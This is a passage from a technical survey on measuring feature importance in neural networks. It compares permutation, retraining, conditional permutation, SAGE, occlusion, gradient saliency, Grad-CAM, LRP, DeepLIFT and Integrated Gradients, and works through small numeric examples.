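Another way to measure importance is to remove the column from the data, train a second model and compare the two models' errors. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, call this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. In the example, the best prediction without x1 is 2 + 0.5·x2, since 2 is the average of |x1|. Its mean squared error is 4/3, the same as for the best prediction without x2. These scores are half the permutation scores because a retrained model can replace the missing input's contribution with its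 average, whereas the original model still uses the wrong value produced by shuffling.

With independent features the two methods often give the same ranking, but with duplicates they can differ completely. Suppose x2 is an exact copy of x1, and the target is simply x1. A network that computes 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 is always right. Shuffling either column gives a score of 8/3, but removing just one column and retraining gives zero, because the other column contains the same information. Another network that is always right might output x1 and give x2 no weight. Shuffling then gives 32/3 for x1 and zero for x2, while retraining still gives zero for both.

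Fisher and colleagues give the retraining score a separate name, algorithm reliance, because it compares two models and does not measure how much either one relies on the feature. The score is useful for deciding whether a measurement is worth collecting. But if two features are copies of each other, both score zero, and dropping every feature with a score of zero would lose the information they share.

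Breiman had already noticed the discrepancy in a diabetes dataset. Shuffling ranked variable 2 first, variable 8 second and variable 6 third. A forest that used only variable 2 had an error rate of 29.7 percent. Adding variable 8 lowered it to 29.4 percent, while adding variable 6 instead lowered it to 26.4 percent. Variable 8 contained some of the same information as variable 2.

In photographs, neighbouring pixels often have nearly the same value. In *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) applied several methods to a network that reads handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each picture has 784 pixels, so the retraining method needs 784 extra training runs. Removing any one pixel made almost no difference to the retrained networks, so the resulting scores were meaningless.

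### Hiding part of a picture

Unlike the two methods above, which give global scores, occlusion gives local ones. It hides part of a single input and records how the prediction changes, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a photo classifier recognised objects or relied on their surroundings. They moved a grey square across each photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest internal feature in one of the later layers responded to lettering on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel.

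The result depends on the size of the square and on what replaces the hidden part. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and uses 35-pixel squares as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that uses random pixel values instead of grey.

The example network shows how much this second choice can matter. At x1 = −3 and x2 = 2, the output is 4. Replacing x1 with its average, zero, lowers the output by 3, and doing the same with x2 lowers it by 1. But if we replace x1 with many values drawn from the data, |x1| averages 2, and the output falls by only 1 on average. For x2 the drop is again 1. So x1 is either three times as important as x2 or equally important, depending on what "hidden" means. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*,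 therefore want studies to report the replacement they used. (Shapley methods for single predictions face the same choice.)

### Inputs that never occur

Shuffling the ages in the wage survey can produce a 20-year-old with 40 years of work experience. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes a similar problem in astronomy, where one feature is a density calculated from the size, width and length of an image. Shuffling any one of these four features creates records in which the density doesn't match the other three. Such records are off-distribution, meaning they are unlike the training data, and nothing in training ensures that a model responds sensibly to them.

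With the duplicate features, a network that computes 11·x1 − 10·x2 is also always right, because x1 and x2 are equal in every real case. Its permutation scores are 121 × 32/3, or about 1,291, for x1 and about 1,067 for x2. The network that outputs x1 alone had scores of 32/3 and zero. The two networks make the same predictions in every real case, yet the first network's score for x1 is 121 times as high. Permutation importance depends only on a model's predictions, as intended, but some of those predictions are for cases that cannot exist, where x1 and x2 differ. Shuffling both columns together, so that they remain equal, gives 32/3 for either network.

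Training is unlikely to produce weights as extreme as 11 and −10, but milder versions of the problem are common. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, trained 100 networks with 20 hidden units each on a target that depended only on x1, plus noise. A second feature, x2, was strongly correlated with x1. The networks' predictions varied much more where x1 and x2 did not match, as they do not in many shuffled cases. This variation raises the error and makes features look more important than they are. Random forests had a more systematic bias because, far from the data, some of their trees based their predictions on x2, which made x2 appear to matter.

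In another of their simulations, the target was a weighted sum of ten features. The first five features had coefficients of 1, and the other coefficients ranged from 0 to 1.5. As the correlation between x1 and x2 rose, permutation importance tended to rank these two higher, although their coefficients stayed at 1.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated this simulation with 2,000 cases and a correlation of 0.9. The forest's scores again exaggerated the importance of x1 and x2. For the neural network, which explained about 99 percent of the variance, the scores for x1 and x2 were close to 0.167, the correct value for uncorrelated features with a coefficient of 1. Borgonovo and colleagues still count this as an error, because their true value for each is 0.033. But the network had evidently learned to add x1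 and x2 with coefficients near 1, and shuffling measured that accurately, whereas 0.033 measures how much x1 adds for someone who already knows x2. Critics of permutation importance often confuse two separate problems, extrapolation and shared information.

The same paper has a clearer case of extrapolation in the Boston Housing dataset, which has 506 entries and 13 features. Shuffling one feature, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the squared error of a regression with interaction terms by about 220. The variance of the house values is 84, so guessing the average would have been far more accurate than using the regression on the shuffled data. A neural network with two layers of seven units was less affected. Its importance score for highway access was about 300 percent higher with unrestricted shuffling than with a restricted form, but the same features ranked highest with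 both methods.

*Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* (2026), which uses permutation importance alongside gradients, warns of the opposite error, that this method can underestimate a feature correlated with another because the model can get similar information from the other one. Both warnings fit the network that computes 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2. The score of 8/3 for each copy is too low compared with the 32/3 for shuffling both together, and too high compared with the zero that each copy adds when the other is already available.

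### Shuffling among similar cases

One remedy is conditional permutation, which shuffles a feature only among cases with similar values of the other features. Strobl and colleagues proposed it for random forests in 2008. In the wage survey, people would swap ages only with others of the same education and experience. Since those two determine age, the swaps would change nothing and age would score zero.

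With many features, few cases are similar in every feature except the one being shuffled. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) points out that the groups then have to be large, which brings back some of the extrapolation. Fisher and colleagues suggest instead predicting the feature from all the others, shuffling the prediction errors among the cases and adding them back to the predictions. This can still produce values outside the feature's normal range. Borgonovo and colleagues avoid that by first converting each feature to a bell-shaped scale according to the rank of its values, and converting it back after the shuffle. They prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if the dependence between the features takes a form known as a Gaussian copula.

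This method requires an extra model for every feature, and the scores depend on that model. In the Boston regression, the method reduced the score for zoning from 220 to 0.72. A second method, which generates artificial substitutes called knockoffs, reduced it only to 54. Both methods were meant to correct the same fault, but their results differ by a factor of 75, which makes the score hard to rely on.

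Conditional permutation also changes the question. For a linear regression, Hooker and colleagues prove that it measures the same thing as retraining, apart from a factor of two:

conditional permutation score = 2 × (coefficient)² × (variance that the other features cannot predict)

A correlation of 0.9 leaves 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent of a feature's variance unpredicted, which roughly accounts for the drop from 0.167 to 0.033. In the ten-feature simulation, conditional permutation and three forms of retraining also ranked the features in the same order for neural networks and forests, apart from random variation. One form of retraining trains a new model on data that includes the shuffled column, so the new model has the same number of inputs as the original.

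For a random forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features, that form of retraining ranked the features differently than ordinary permutation did. Temperature was important by ordinary permutation but quite unimportant after retraining, probably because the dataset also records how warm it felt. Hooker and colleagues recommend against ordinary permutation and favour measures that involve an additional model. But the low score for temperature after retraining does not show that the original forest made little use of it.

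*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* argues that conditional permutation can substantially underestimate the importance of correlated features. This is a problem when looking for features that carry information about the target, but not when looking for features that could be dropped. *TRIP* (2025) offers a less drastic approach, a statistical test of whether extrapolation has inflated the ordinary scores. Users can keep those scores if the test finds no inflation and switch to conditional permutation if it does.

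### SAGE

When duplicate features both score zero, their scores don't show how much they contribute to a model's accuracy. Covert and colleagues proposed SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) to divide the credit between them. SAGE starts with no features, when the best available prediction is the model's average output. It then adds features one at a time and credits each with the resulting drop in error. Averaging this credit over all possible orders gives each feature its Shapley value. These values add up to the total reduction in error.

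With duplicate features and a perfect model, whichever copy is added first removes the entire error of 16/3 and the second removes nothing, so each gets 8/3 on average. In the original example network, where the inputs are independent, the order does not matter and each input gets 4/3.

To predict with only some of the features, SAGE averages the model's output over possible values of the missing ones. By definition, these values must be realistic given the known ones, so x2 gets 8/3 even in the network that outputs x1 alone, because x1 can be worked out from x2. Realistic values are hard to generate, so the practical version draws values from the whole dataset regardless of the known ones. This gives the unused copy zero but brings back off-distribution inputs, a drawback Covert and colleagues acknowledge.

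The table compares the scores of x1 and x2, in that order, for two networks that are always right when x2 is a copy of x1.

| Measure | Extra work | Network computing x1 | Network computing 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | New predictions only | 32/3, 0 | 8/3, 8/3 |
| Conditional permutation | A model of each feature | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Retraining | A training run per feature | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
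| SAGE as defined | A model of the features and many predictions | 8/3, 8/3 | 8/3, 8/3 |
| SAGE in practice | Many predictions | 16/3, 0 | 8/3, 8/3 |

The number of possible orders grows so fast with the number of inputs that SAGE has to sample them. Sampling takes far more predictions than shuffling each column once, but 100 to 10,000 times fewer than computing Shapley values for every case and averaging them.

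It is unclear whether the extra computation makes SAGE more useful than permutation importance. Covert and colleagues retrained models on random subsets of features and measured the correlation between each subset's total score and its model's performance. For the MNIST network, the correlation was 0.487 for SAGE and 0.486 for permutation importance, compared with −0.454 for retraining without single pixels. On four other datasets, with other kinds of model, the correlations for SAGE and permutation importance were within 0.004 of each other. However, networks retrained on the pixels SAGE scored highest were the most accurate, while permutation importance gave noisy and often negative scores in the middle of the image, where the digits are.

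### Choosing a measure

Ordinary permutation on held-out cases is still the first choice for auditing one model, as long as correlated columns are shuffled together or a test such as TRIP finds no inflation. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* describes it as more reliable than Gini importance, even though shuffling creates impossible records. Retraining is the most direct way to decide which data to collect, preferably with groups of related features removed together. For networks that take days to train, conditional permutation approximates retraining with less computation. Training a single network with randomly masked inputs from the start also saves training runs. SAGE suits a report on how a model's accuracy divides among its features, and occlusion suits a question about one photograph.

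None of these measures shows whether a different model could predict equally well without a given feature. Fisher and colleagues address this with model class reliance, the range of reliance scores among all models of a given type that predict nearly as well as a chosen reference model. If even the lowest score is high, every good model of that type relies heavily on the feature. If two features are exact duplicates, the lowest score for each indicates no reliance, since a model can always use the other one. Fisher and colleagues worked out how to compute the range for linear models and some kernel methods, but left neural networks as an open problem.

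## Gradients as a measure of importance (from 2010)

Convolutional networks apply the same small sets of weights at every position in an image. By 2013 they classified photographs impressively well, but Zeiler and Fergus noted that nobody clearly understood why. An importance score for a pixel across all images means little, so researchers turned to explaining single predictions. Occlusion, which covers part of the image with a grey square, needs a new prediction for every position of the square, while the gradient gives every pixel a score in a single calculation.

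### The slope at one case

Before deep image networks became common, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) argued for explaining single predictions in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. They objected that existing methods took an "ensemble view", in which effects that differ between cases can cancel out. They explained a prediction by the gradient of the predicted probability with respect to the input features at that case. A positive slope for a feature means a small increase in it would raise the probability, and a slope near zero means the increase would hardly change the probability.

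They tried this on a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations from the counts of 142 molecular substructures. The model was a Gaussian process, which is related to kernel machines, rather than a neural network. Across 4,512 test compounds, nine of the ten substructures known to cause mutations ranked near the top by average slope, and the five known to counteract them had an average rank of 138 out of 142. Epoxides, one of the ten, had positive slopes in almost all the ordinary compounds that contained them, but slopes just below zero in steroids. This matched what chemists had known since 1983, that steroids are immune to the effect of epoxides. A single global score for epoxides would not have shown the difference.

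Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to deep image networks. If a class score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would show the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given photograph I₀ its score is approximately

score(I) ≈ w·I + b

where w is the gradient of the score at I₀. Computing w takes one backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, except that it finds the slope for each pixel and not for each weight. A colour pixel has three values and therefore three slopes, and the method keeps the largest in absolute value. The resulting picture is a saliency map. Its brightest pixels are those where the smallest change would affect the score most.

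Simonyan and colleagues also used the maps to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet competition. The most and least salient pixels guided how they separated the object from the background. Their error rate was 46.4 percent, against 29.9 percent for the winner, but their network had been trained only on class labels, not object locations. So the pixels with the largest gradients tend to lie on the object.

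The "partial derivatives" method, which uses slopes to measure feature importance in networks with tabular data, goes back to at least 1995. Kärkkäinen's *Assessment of Feature Saliency of MLP using Analytic Sensitivity* (2015) proposed averaging the absolute slopes over the training data, which is closely related to the average squared slopes on the diagonal of the AGOP. To check the scores, Kärkkäinen trained networks on every possible subset of the features in three small datasets. For wheat seeds, the best network used exactly the three features, out of seven, that had the highest scores. The scores matched the results less well for types of glass, where the most accurate networks used the second feature even though its score ranked only seventh of nine.

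In the example network, the gradient is (1, 0.5) at x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, and (−1, 0.5) at x1 = −2. Averaged over the data, it is (0, 0.5), because the positive and negative slopes for x1 cancel out, so x1 appears to have no effect. The average of the absolute slopes is (1, 0.5), which drops the direction of the effects and makes x1 look twice as important as x2, although the two were tied in the random forest and in permutation importance. Both |x1| and 0.5·x2 have a range of 4, from 0 to 4 and from −2 to 2. But |x1| covers its range twice, first falling and then rising, so its slope is twice as steep.

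### Exact coefficients inside a region

A ReLU unit is on when its input is positive. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network computes a linear formula, as a linear regression does, and the gradient contains the coefficients. The example network has four regions where no unit switches, one for each combination of signs of x1 and x2. It computes x1 + 0.5·x2 in the two where x1 is positive and −x1 + 0.5·x2 in the other two. The coefficients are exact, but only inside their region. For example, the formula that holds at (2, 1) gives −2 at (−3, 2), where the network outputs 4.

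*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure called RENTT that turns a ReLU network into an equivalent tree. Each level of the tree corresponds to one hidden unit, and each node tests whether that unit is on. Unlike the nodes of an ordinary decision tree, these compare a weighted sum of all the features with a threshold. The path to a leaf determines which units are on, and the leaf contains the network's linear formula for that region of inputs. On a network trained to compute |x|, RENTT recovered the slopes of −1 and 1.

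The number of possible leaves doubles with every hidden unit. Twelve units allow 4,096 leaves, and 96 units allow about 8 × 10²⁸. RENTT therefore builds only the branches that cases in the data take, and a new case that needs a missing branch has to be run through the original network. Monke and colleagues computed importances mostly for networks with 12 hidden units, and their largest had 96. They estimate that 10,000 hidden units would need between 31 and 630 gigabytes of memory, and their software does not yet handle convolutional networks. The full tree is therefore practical for small networks on tabular data. A single prediction doesn't require the tree, because one backward pass gives the same coefficients in a network of any size.

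RENTT distinguishes a feature's effect, which is its coefficient, from its contribution, which is the coefficient times the feature's value. Other methods often mix up the two. At x1 = −3 and x2 = 2, the effects are −1 and 0.5, and the contributions are 3 and 1, which add up to the output of 4. As with humidity in the bicycle regression, a contribution depends on where the feature's zero lies. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that classify the same handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 in one and from −1 to 0 in the other. Their gradients were identical, but multiplying the gradients by the pixel values gave different results.

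Monke and colleagues call RENTT's scores "ground truth". The term is fair for the coefficients within a region, but combining regions involves the same choices as before. Their global effect is a signed average over the regions, which would be zero for x1. This average also gives every region equal weight, whether the region contains one case or thousands.

### Saturation

A slope describes only small changes, and sometimes those are not the ones that matter. Take a network that computes

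f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a network's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a saliency map would mark x as irrelevant, even though raising x from 0 to 2 increased the output from 0 to 1. This problem is called saturation. Occlusion could reveal the effect by setting x back to zero, which would return the output to 0.

Baehrens and colleagues found a similar problem at the centre of a cluster of cases, where the probability of the class peaks and all slopes are zero. They suggested using second derivatives, which show the features along which the probability curves down from its peak. This doesn't work where the function is flat, and a ReLU network has no curvature inside any of its linear regions. Integrated Gradients, a later method, instead adds up the slopes along a path from a baseline to the case.

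### SmoothGrad

Saliency maps of photographs usually look grainy, with bright dots scattered over the object and the background. *SmoothGrad* (2017), by Smilkov and colleagues, reduces the grain by averaging. The method makes many copies of the photograph, adds different random noise to each, computes a saliency map for every copy and averages the maps:

smoothed map = (1/n) Σ (map of the photograph + noiseᵢ)

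According to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021), the maps were sharpest when the standard deviation of the noise was about 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values.

Averaging smooths out sharp bends. In the example network, the slope at x1 = 0.1, just to the right of the bend in |x1|, is 1. With noise of 0.8, which is 10 percent of the range, about 55 percent of the copies have a positive x1 and a slope of 1, while 45 percent have a negative x1 and a slope of -1, so the average slope is 0.1. At x1 = 2, the average slope is still 0.99. Because the smoothed score describes a neighbourhood of the case, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it slightly less precise as a local attribution than the plain gradient.

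SmoothGrad does little about saturation. In the network above, if x ranges from 0 to 2 and the noise is 20 percent of that range, fewer than one in a hundred noisy copies of x = 2 would fall below 1, where the slope is not zero.

It is also not certain that the grain is an error. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a unit switches, so two photographs that look the same can have quite different maps. *SmoothGrad* attributes the grain to these jumps, but only as a conjecture, and allows that the noise may simply affect some textures more than others. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) leaves open whether the grain reflects real features of the model. If it does, a smoother map is easier to read but less accurate.

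### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM avoids the grain by working with internal features instead of pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a set of small grids, each of which records how strongly one internal feature responds in each part of the picture. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, sets out the calculation. It starts with an ordinary prediction and stores the grids A₁, A₂ and so on. A backward pass then gives the slope of the class score with respect to every cell of every grid. The average slope over a grid becomes that grid's weight, and the heatmap is

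heatmap = ReLU(w₁·A₁ + w₂·A₂ + …)

The ReLU removes areas that count against the class. Finally, the heatmap is stretched to the size of the photograph and laid over it.

Suppose one grid responds to pointed ears and has a weight of 0.6 for "cat", and another responds to water and has a weight of −0.2. A cell over the cat's ears, with responses of 2 and 1, gets 0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1, so it appears bright. A cell over the pond behind the cat, with responses of 0 and 3, gets −0.6, which the ReLU turns into zero, so it appears dark.

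Grad-CAM produces a coarse map. In the widely used ResNet networks, the last grids have 7 by 7 cells for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covers about a thousand pixels. Averaging the slopes also discards differences between the cells of a grid. The variant HiResCAM keeps these differences by multiplying each cell by its own slope. The two methods agree if the network simply averages each grid before its final layer, because all the slopes within a grid are then equal.

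Grad-CAM is fast. Cai ran it on 50,000 photographs in 30 minutes, while ScoreCAM, which replaces the gradients with hundreds of extra predictions per photograph, took over 32 hours. Its heatmaps can also give clues to why a network made a mistake. When a ResNet mistook a tiger shark for a hammerhead, the heatmap for "hammerhead" covered only the tail, whereas it covered the whole body for sharks that the network classified correctly.

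### Scores or probabilities

A network that chooses between classes first computes a raw score z for each one. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(class c) = e^(z_c) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

Simonyan and colleagues used raw class scores rather than probabilities because they wanted to focus on one class, and the probability of a class can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Raw scores are still common, and Sarpong and Commey define attributions for them in their 2026 survey.

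Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that raw scores are partly arbitrary. Adding the same amount to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same number, so no probability changes. The amount can be any function of the input. Suppose the score is x1 for "cat" and −x1 for "dog". The gradient of the cat score is (1, 0), so x2 has no importance. If we add 5·x2 to both scores, the gradient becomes (1, 5), and x2 looks five times as important as x1. At x1 = 1, the probability of "cat" is 88 percent in both versions, whatever x2 is. Two networks with the same predictions can therefore have different raw-score gradients, which is similar to the problem with weight formulas.

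Weight decay may be part of the reason saliency maps of ordinary networks still look sensible. In the cat and dog example, the squared weights add up to 52 with the extra term and 2 without it, so a penalty on them would remove the term. Srinivas and Fleuret have another explanation. A raw score can be treated as an estimate, on a logarithmic scale, of how common such an image is within the class. The gradient of the cat score then shows what would make the picture more typical of cats, which need not be what the network uses to tell cats from dogs.

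To test this, Srinivas and Fleuret trained networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with penalties that made the scores better or worse as estimates of this kind. They then replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the picture's average value and measured accuracy, which was highest for the networks with better estimates and lowest for those with worse ones. The networks with better estimates might just cope better with damaged pictures, so in a second experiment they used the gradients of all the networks to choose pixels for one ordinary network. Gradients from the networks with better estimates identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels more reliably than its own gradients did. This is awkward for a method meant to explain one particular network, and Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using raw-score gradients for interpretation.

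An alternative is to take the gradient of the probability, which such shifts cannot affect. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) generally favours this, but makes an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM because probabilities saturate. Cai gives an example in which a network's probability for "axolotl" was so close to 1 (above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵) that the probability heatmap failed to highlight the animal, although the raw-score heatmap did. On a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the raw-score heatmap for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog, but the probability heatmap did not. Cai proves that the probability version subtracts the heatmaps of the other classes, weighted by their probabilities, which removes the dog but leaves almost nothing when the other probabilities are close to zero.

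Cai's compromise is to add the raw score to the logarithm of the probability. This handles both photographs, but the arbitrary shift affects the result again because the sum includes the raw score. For a choice between two classes, the difference between their scores is unaffected by the shift, and its slope does not fade as the network becomes more certain. In the cat and dog example, the difference is 2·x1 with or without the extra term. However, this difference explains only why the network preferred a cat to a dog, and with a thousand classes someone has to choose which classes to compare.

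Experiments have not settled whether to use probabilities or raw scores. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that Grad-CAM and related methods did better with probabilities, while methods that add up gradients along a path did better with raw scores. Lerma and Lucas recommend the opposite in both cases. For plain gradients, the benchmark's results varied, with probabilities sometimes doing better and raw scores sometimes doing better.

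## Dividing one prediction among its inputs (2015 to 2017)

A gradient shows how a prediction would respond to a small change in each feature. A loan applicant with a low score usually wants to know instead how much each feature contributed to that score. A linear regression provides these contributions, because its terms add up to the prediction. Between 2015 and 2017, researchers proposed three methods that break down a neural network's prediction in a similar way: layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients.

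Completeness is the property that the attributions a₁, a₂ and so on add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

Here x is the case and x′ is the baseline, an input that stands for the features being absent. In a linear regression with a baseline of all zeros, each feature's attribution is its term w·x, and the baseline prediction is the constant b. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan consider completeness especially desirable when the size of the output matters, as in a model that sets insurance premiums.

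Multiplying each slope by the value of its feature sometimes gives scores that add up to the output. In the example network at x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, the slopes are 1 and 0.5, so the scores are 2 and 0.5, and the output is 2.5. But the method fails under saturation. In the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the slope at x = 2 is zero, so the score is zero even though the output is 1.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

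Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the output and work backwards. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output as a quantity of "relevance" and hands it down from layer to layer until it reaches the inputs. Under the conservation rule, every layer holds the same total:

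f(x) = total relevance of the last hidden layer = … = total relevance of the inputs

Conservation alone does not guarantee a sensible answer. One could split a regression's prediction in proportion to the absolute size of each term, and the total would be right. But every feature would then get the same sign as the prediction, including those that pushed it the other way. Bach and colleagues therefore divide a unit's relevance according to what each input contributed, with its sign. If input i sends zᵢⱼ = xᵢ·wᵢⱼ to unit j, and these contributions plus the unit's constant add up to zⱼ, the input receives

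Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

from that unit. Its relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the units it feeds.

At (2, 1), the unit ReLU(x1) contributes 2 to the example network's output and ReLU(x2) contributes 0.5, while the other two units are off. Each unit has only one input and assigns its whole contribution to that input, so x1 gets 2 and x2 gets 0.5.

When a unit has several inputs, the formula can produce very large scores if their contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 2 receives 3 from one input and −1 from another. The formula gives them scores of 3 and −1. If the contributions were 3 and −2.99, their sum would be 0.01, and the scores would be 600 and −598. Bach and colleagues suggest adding a small number ε to the size of the denominator, which keeps the scores bounded but loses some relevance.

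Their other remedy is the αβ-rule, which divides the positive and negative contributions by separate totals. In the notation of *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), it multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative ones by β, with α − β = 1. For contributions of 3 and −1, setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives scores of 2 and 0, while α = 2 and β = 1 gives 4 and −2. Each pair adds up to 2, as do the original contributions. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm, so all of these results count as LRP.

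The basic formula also assigns a share of the relevance to each unit's constant, and that share never reaches the inputs. One can instead redistribute it among the inputs, and this choice matters in the later dispute over the method.

LRP's heatmaps are more informative than a map of absolute slopes because their values have signs. Bach and colleagues also applied the method to an older kind of image classifier that was not a neural network. In photographs of aeroplanes, blue sky seemed to count in favour of "aeroplane", while the planes' tails consistently counted against it. A classifier for cats responded to wood and plaster whose texture resembled fur.

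For ReLU networks, however, the basic LRP formula is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input, as *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) notes. In practice, LRP's modified rules distinguish it from that method. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) describes one with a parameter γ, which gives extra weight to positive contributions. At γ = 0, the rule reduces to gradient times input, and the explanations are typically noisy. Larger values make the explanations more robust, and the computation still takes only one forward and one backward pass.

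### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, observe that gradient times input implicitly compares the case with an input of all zeros. Their method, DeepLIFT, lets the user choose this baseline, which they call the reference. It runs the network on both the case and the reference and records how much the input and output of every hidden unit differ between the two runs. For a ReLU unit, the ratio of these differences is the multiplier:

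mⱼ = (ReLU(zⱼ) − ReLU(zⱼ′)) / (zⱼ − zⱼ′)

The multiplier replaces the slope in the backward pass. With one hidden layer, input weights wᵢⱼ and output weights vⱼ, the score of input i is

Cᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · mⱼ · vⱼ

In the example network, moving from a reference of zeros to (2, 1) raises both the input and the output of ReLU(x1) by 2, so its multiplier is 1. The same change lowers the input of ReLU(−x1) by 2 but leaves its output at zero, so its multiplier is 0. The score of x1 is therefore 2 × 1 = 2, and the same calculation gives x2 a score of 0.5.

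In the saturated network, raising x from 0 to 2 takes the ReLU unit's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The multiplier is 0.5, even though the slope at x = 2 is zero, so x gets a score of 1, the full change in the output.

DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in an input's score. The function ReLU(x − 10) outputs 0 when x is below 10 and only 0.01 at x = 10.01. Gradient times input gives x a score of 0 below 10 but 10.01 at x = 10.01, and assigns the remaining −10 to the constant. DeepLIFT gives x a score of 0.01 at that point.

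Shrikumar and colleagues also remove the arbitrary shift in raw class scores by subtracting each feature's mean contribution over all classes. In the cat and dog example, this removes the extra 5·x2 from both scores.

A harder case is min(x1, x2), the smaller of two inputs. A network can compute it as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2). At (1, 3), with a reference of zeros, the ReLU outputs zero in both runs, so its multiplier is zero. DeepLIFT then gives x1 all of the output of 1 and x2 nothing, even though setting x2 to zero would also reduce the output to zero. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) makes the general point that scores from a backward pass are hard to relate to any particular change in the output.

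Shrikumar and colleagues consider this result misleading and propose a second rule, RevealCancel. It averages the effect of the positive contributions to a unit with and without the negative ones, and does the same for the negative contributions with and without the positive ones. For min(x1, x2), RevealCancel assigns half of the output to each input.

They tested both rules on simulated DNA, where they knew which patterns mattered because they had inserted them. A network had to recognise 200-letter sequences that contained the binding patterns of two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. This task is much like the minimum, since the output stays low if either pattern is missing. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the original DeepLIFT rule all sometimes gave TAL1 a score of zero or less in sequences with both patterns. Using RevealCancel on the fully connected layer corrected this, but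 using it on every layer made the scores noisier.

In a second experiment, they erased up to 157 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten digit to make the network classify it as a different digit, choosing pixels by their scores for the two classes. RevealCancel worked best. Integrated Gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggests saturation is uncommon in networks trained on these simple pictures.

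### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients needs no special rule for any kind of unit. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the case, averages each feature's slope along the way, and multiplies the average by the change in the feature:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t·(x − x′)) dt

The input is the baseline at t = 0 and the case at t = 1. The slopes account for every change in the output along the line, so the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).

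In the example network, the slopes are 1 and 0.5 all the way from (0, 0) to (2, 1), so the scores are again 2 and 0.5. In the saturated network, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

In practice, a computer adds up the slopes at a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually came within 5 percent of the exact integral, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. If the scores do not add up to the difference between the two predictions, as completeness requires, the calculation needs more points. This check cannot detect a bad baseline, because completeness holds for any baseline.

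The method helped find faults in models. In a network that classified questions by the type of answer, the word "charles" counted as evidence for a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, several atoms in the same molecule had identical scores even though they were bonded to different atoms. The cause was a flaw in the architecture, which treated atoms alike if they were of the same type and had the same number of each kind of bond.

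DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients produce very similar scores for most models, according to *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, and DeepLIFT is often much faster. But DeepLIFT can give erratic scores in networks that multiply internal values together, while Integrated Gradients still gives reasonable ones.

### The baseline is part of the question

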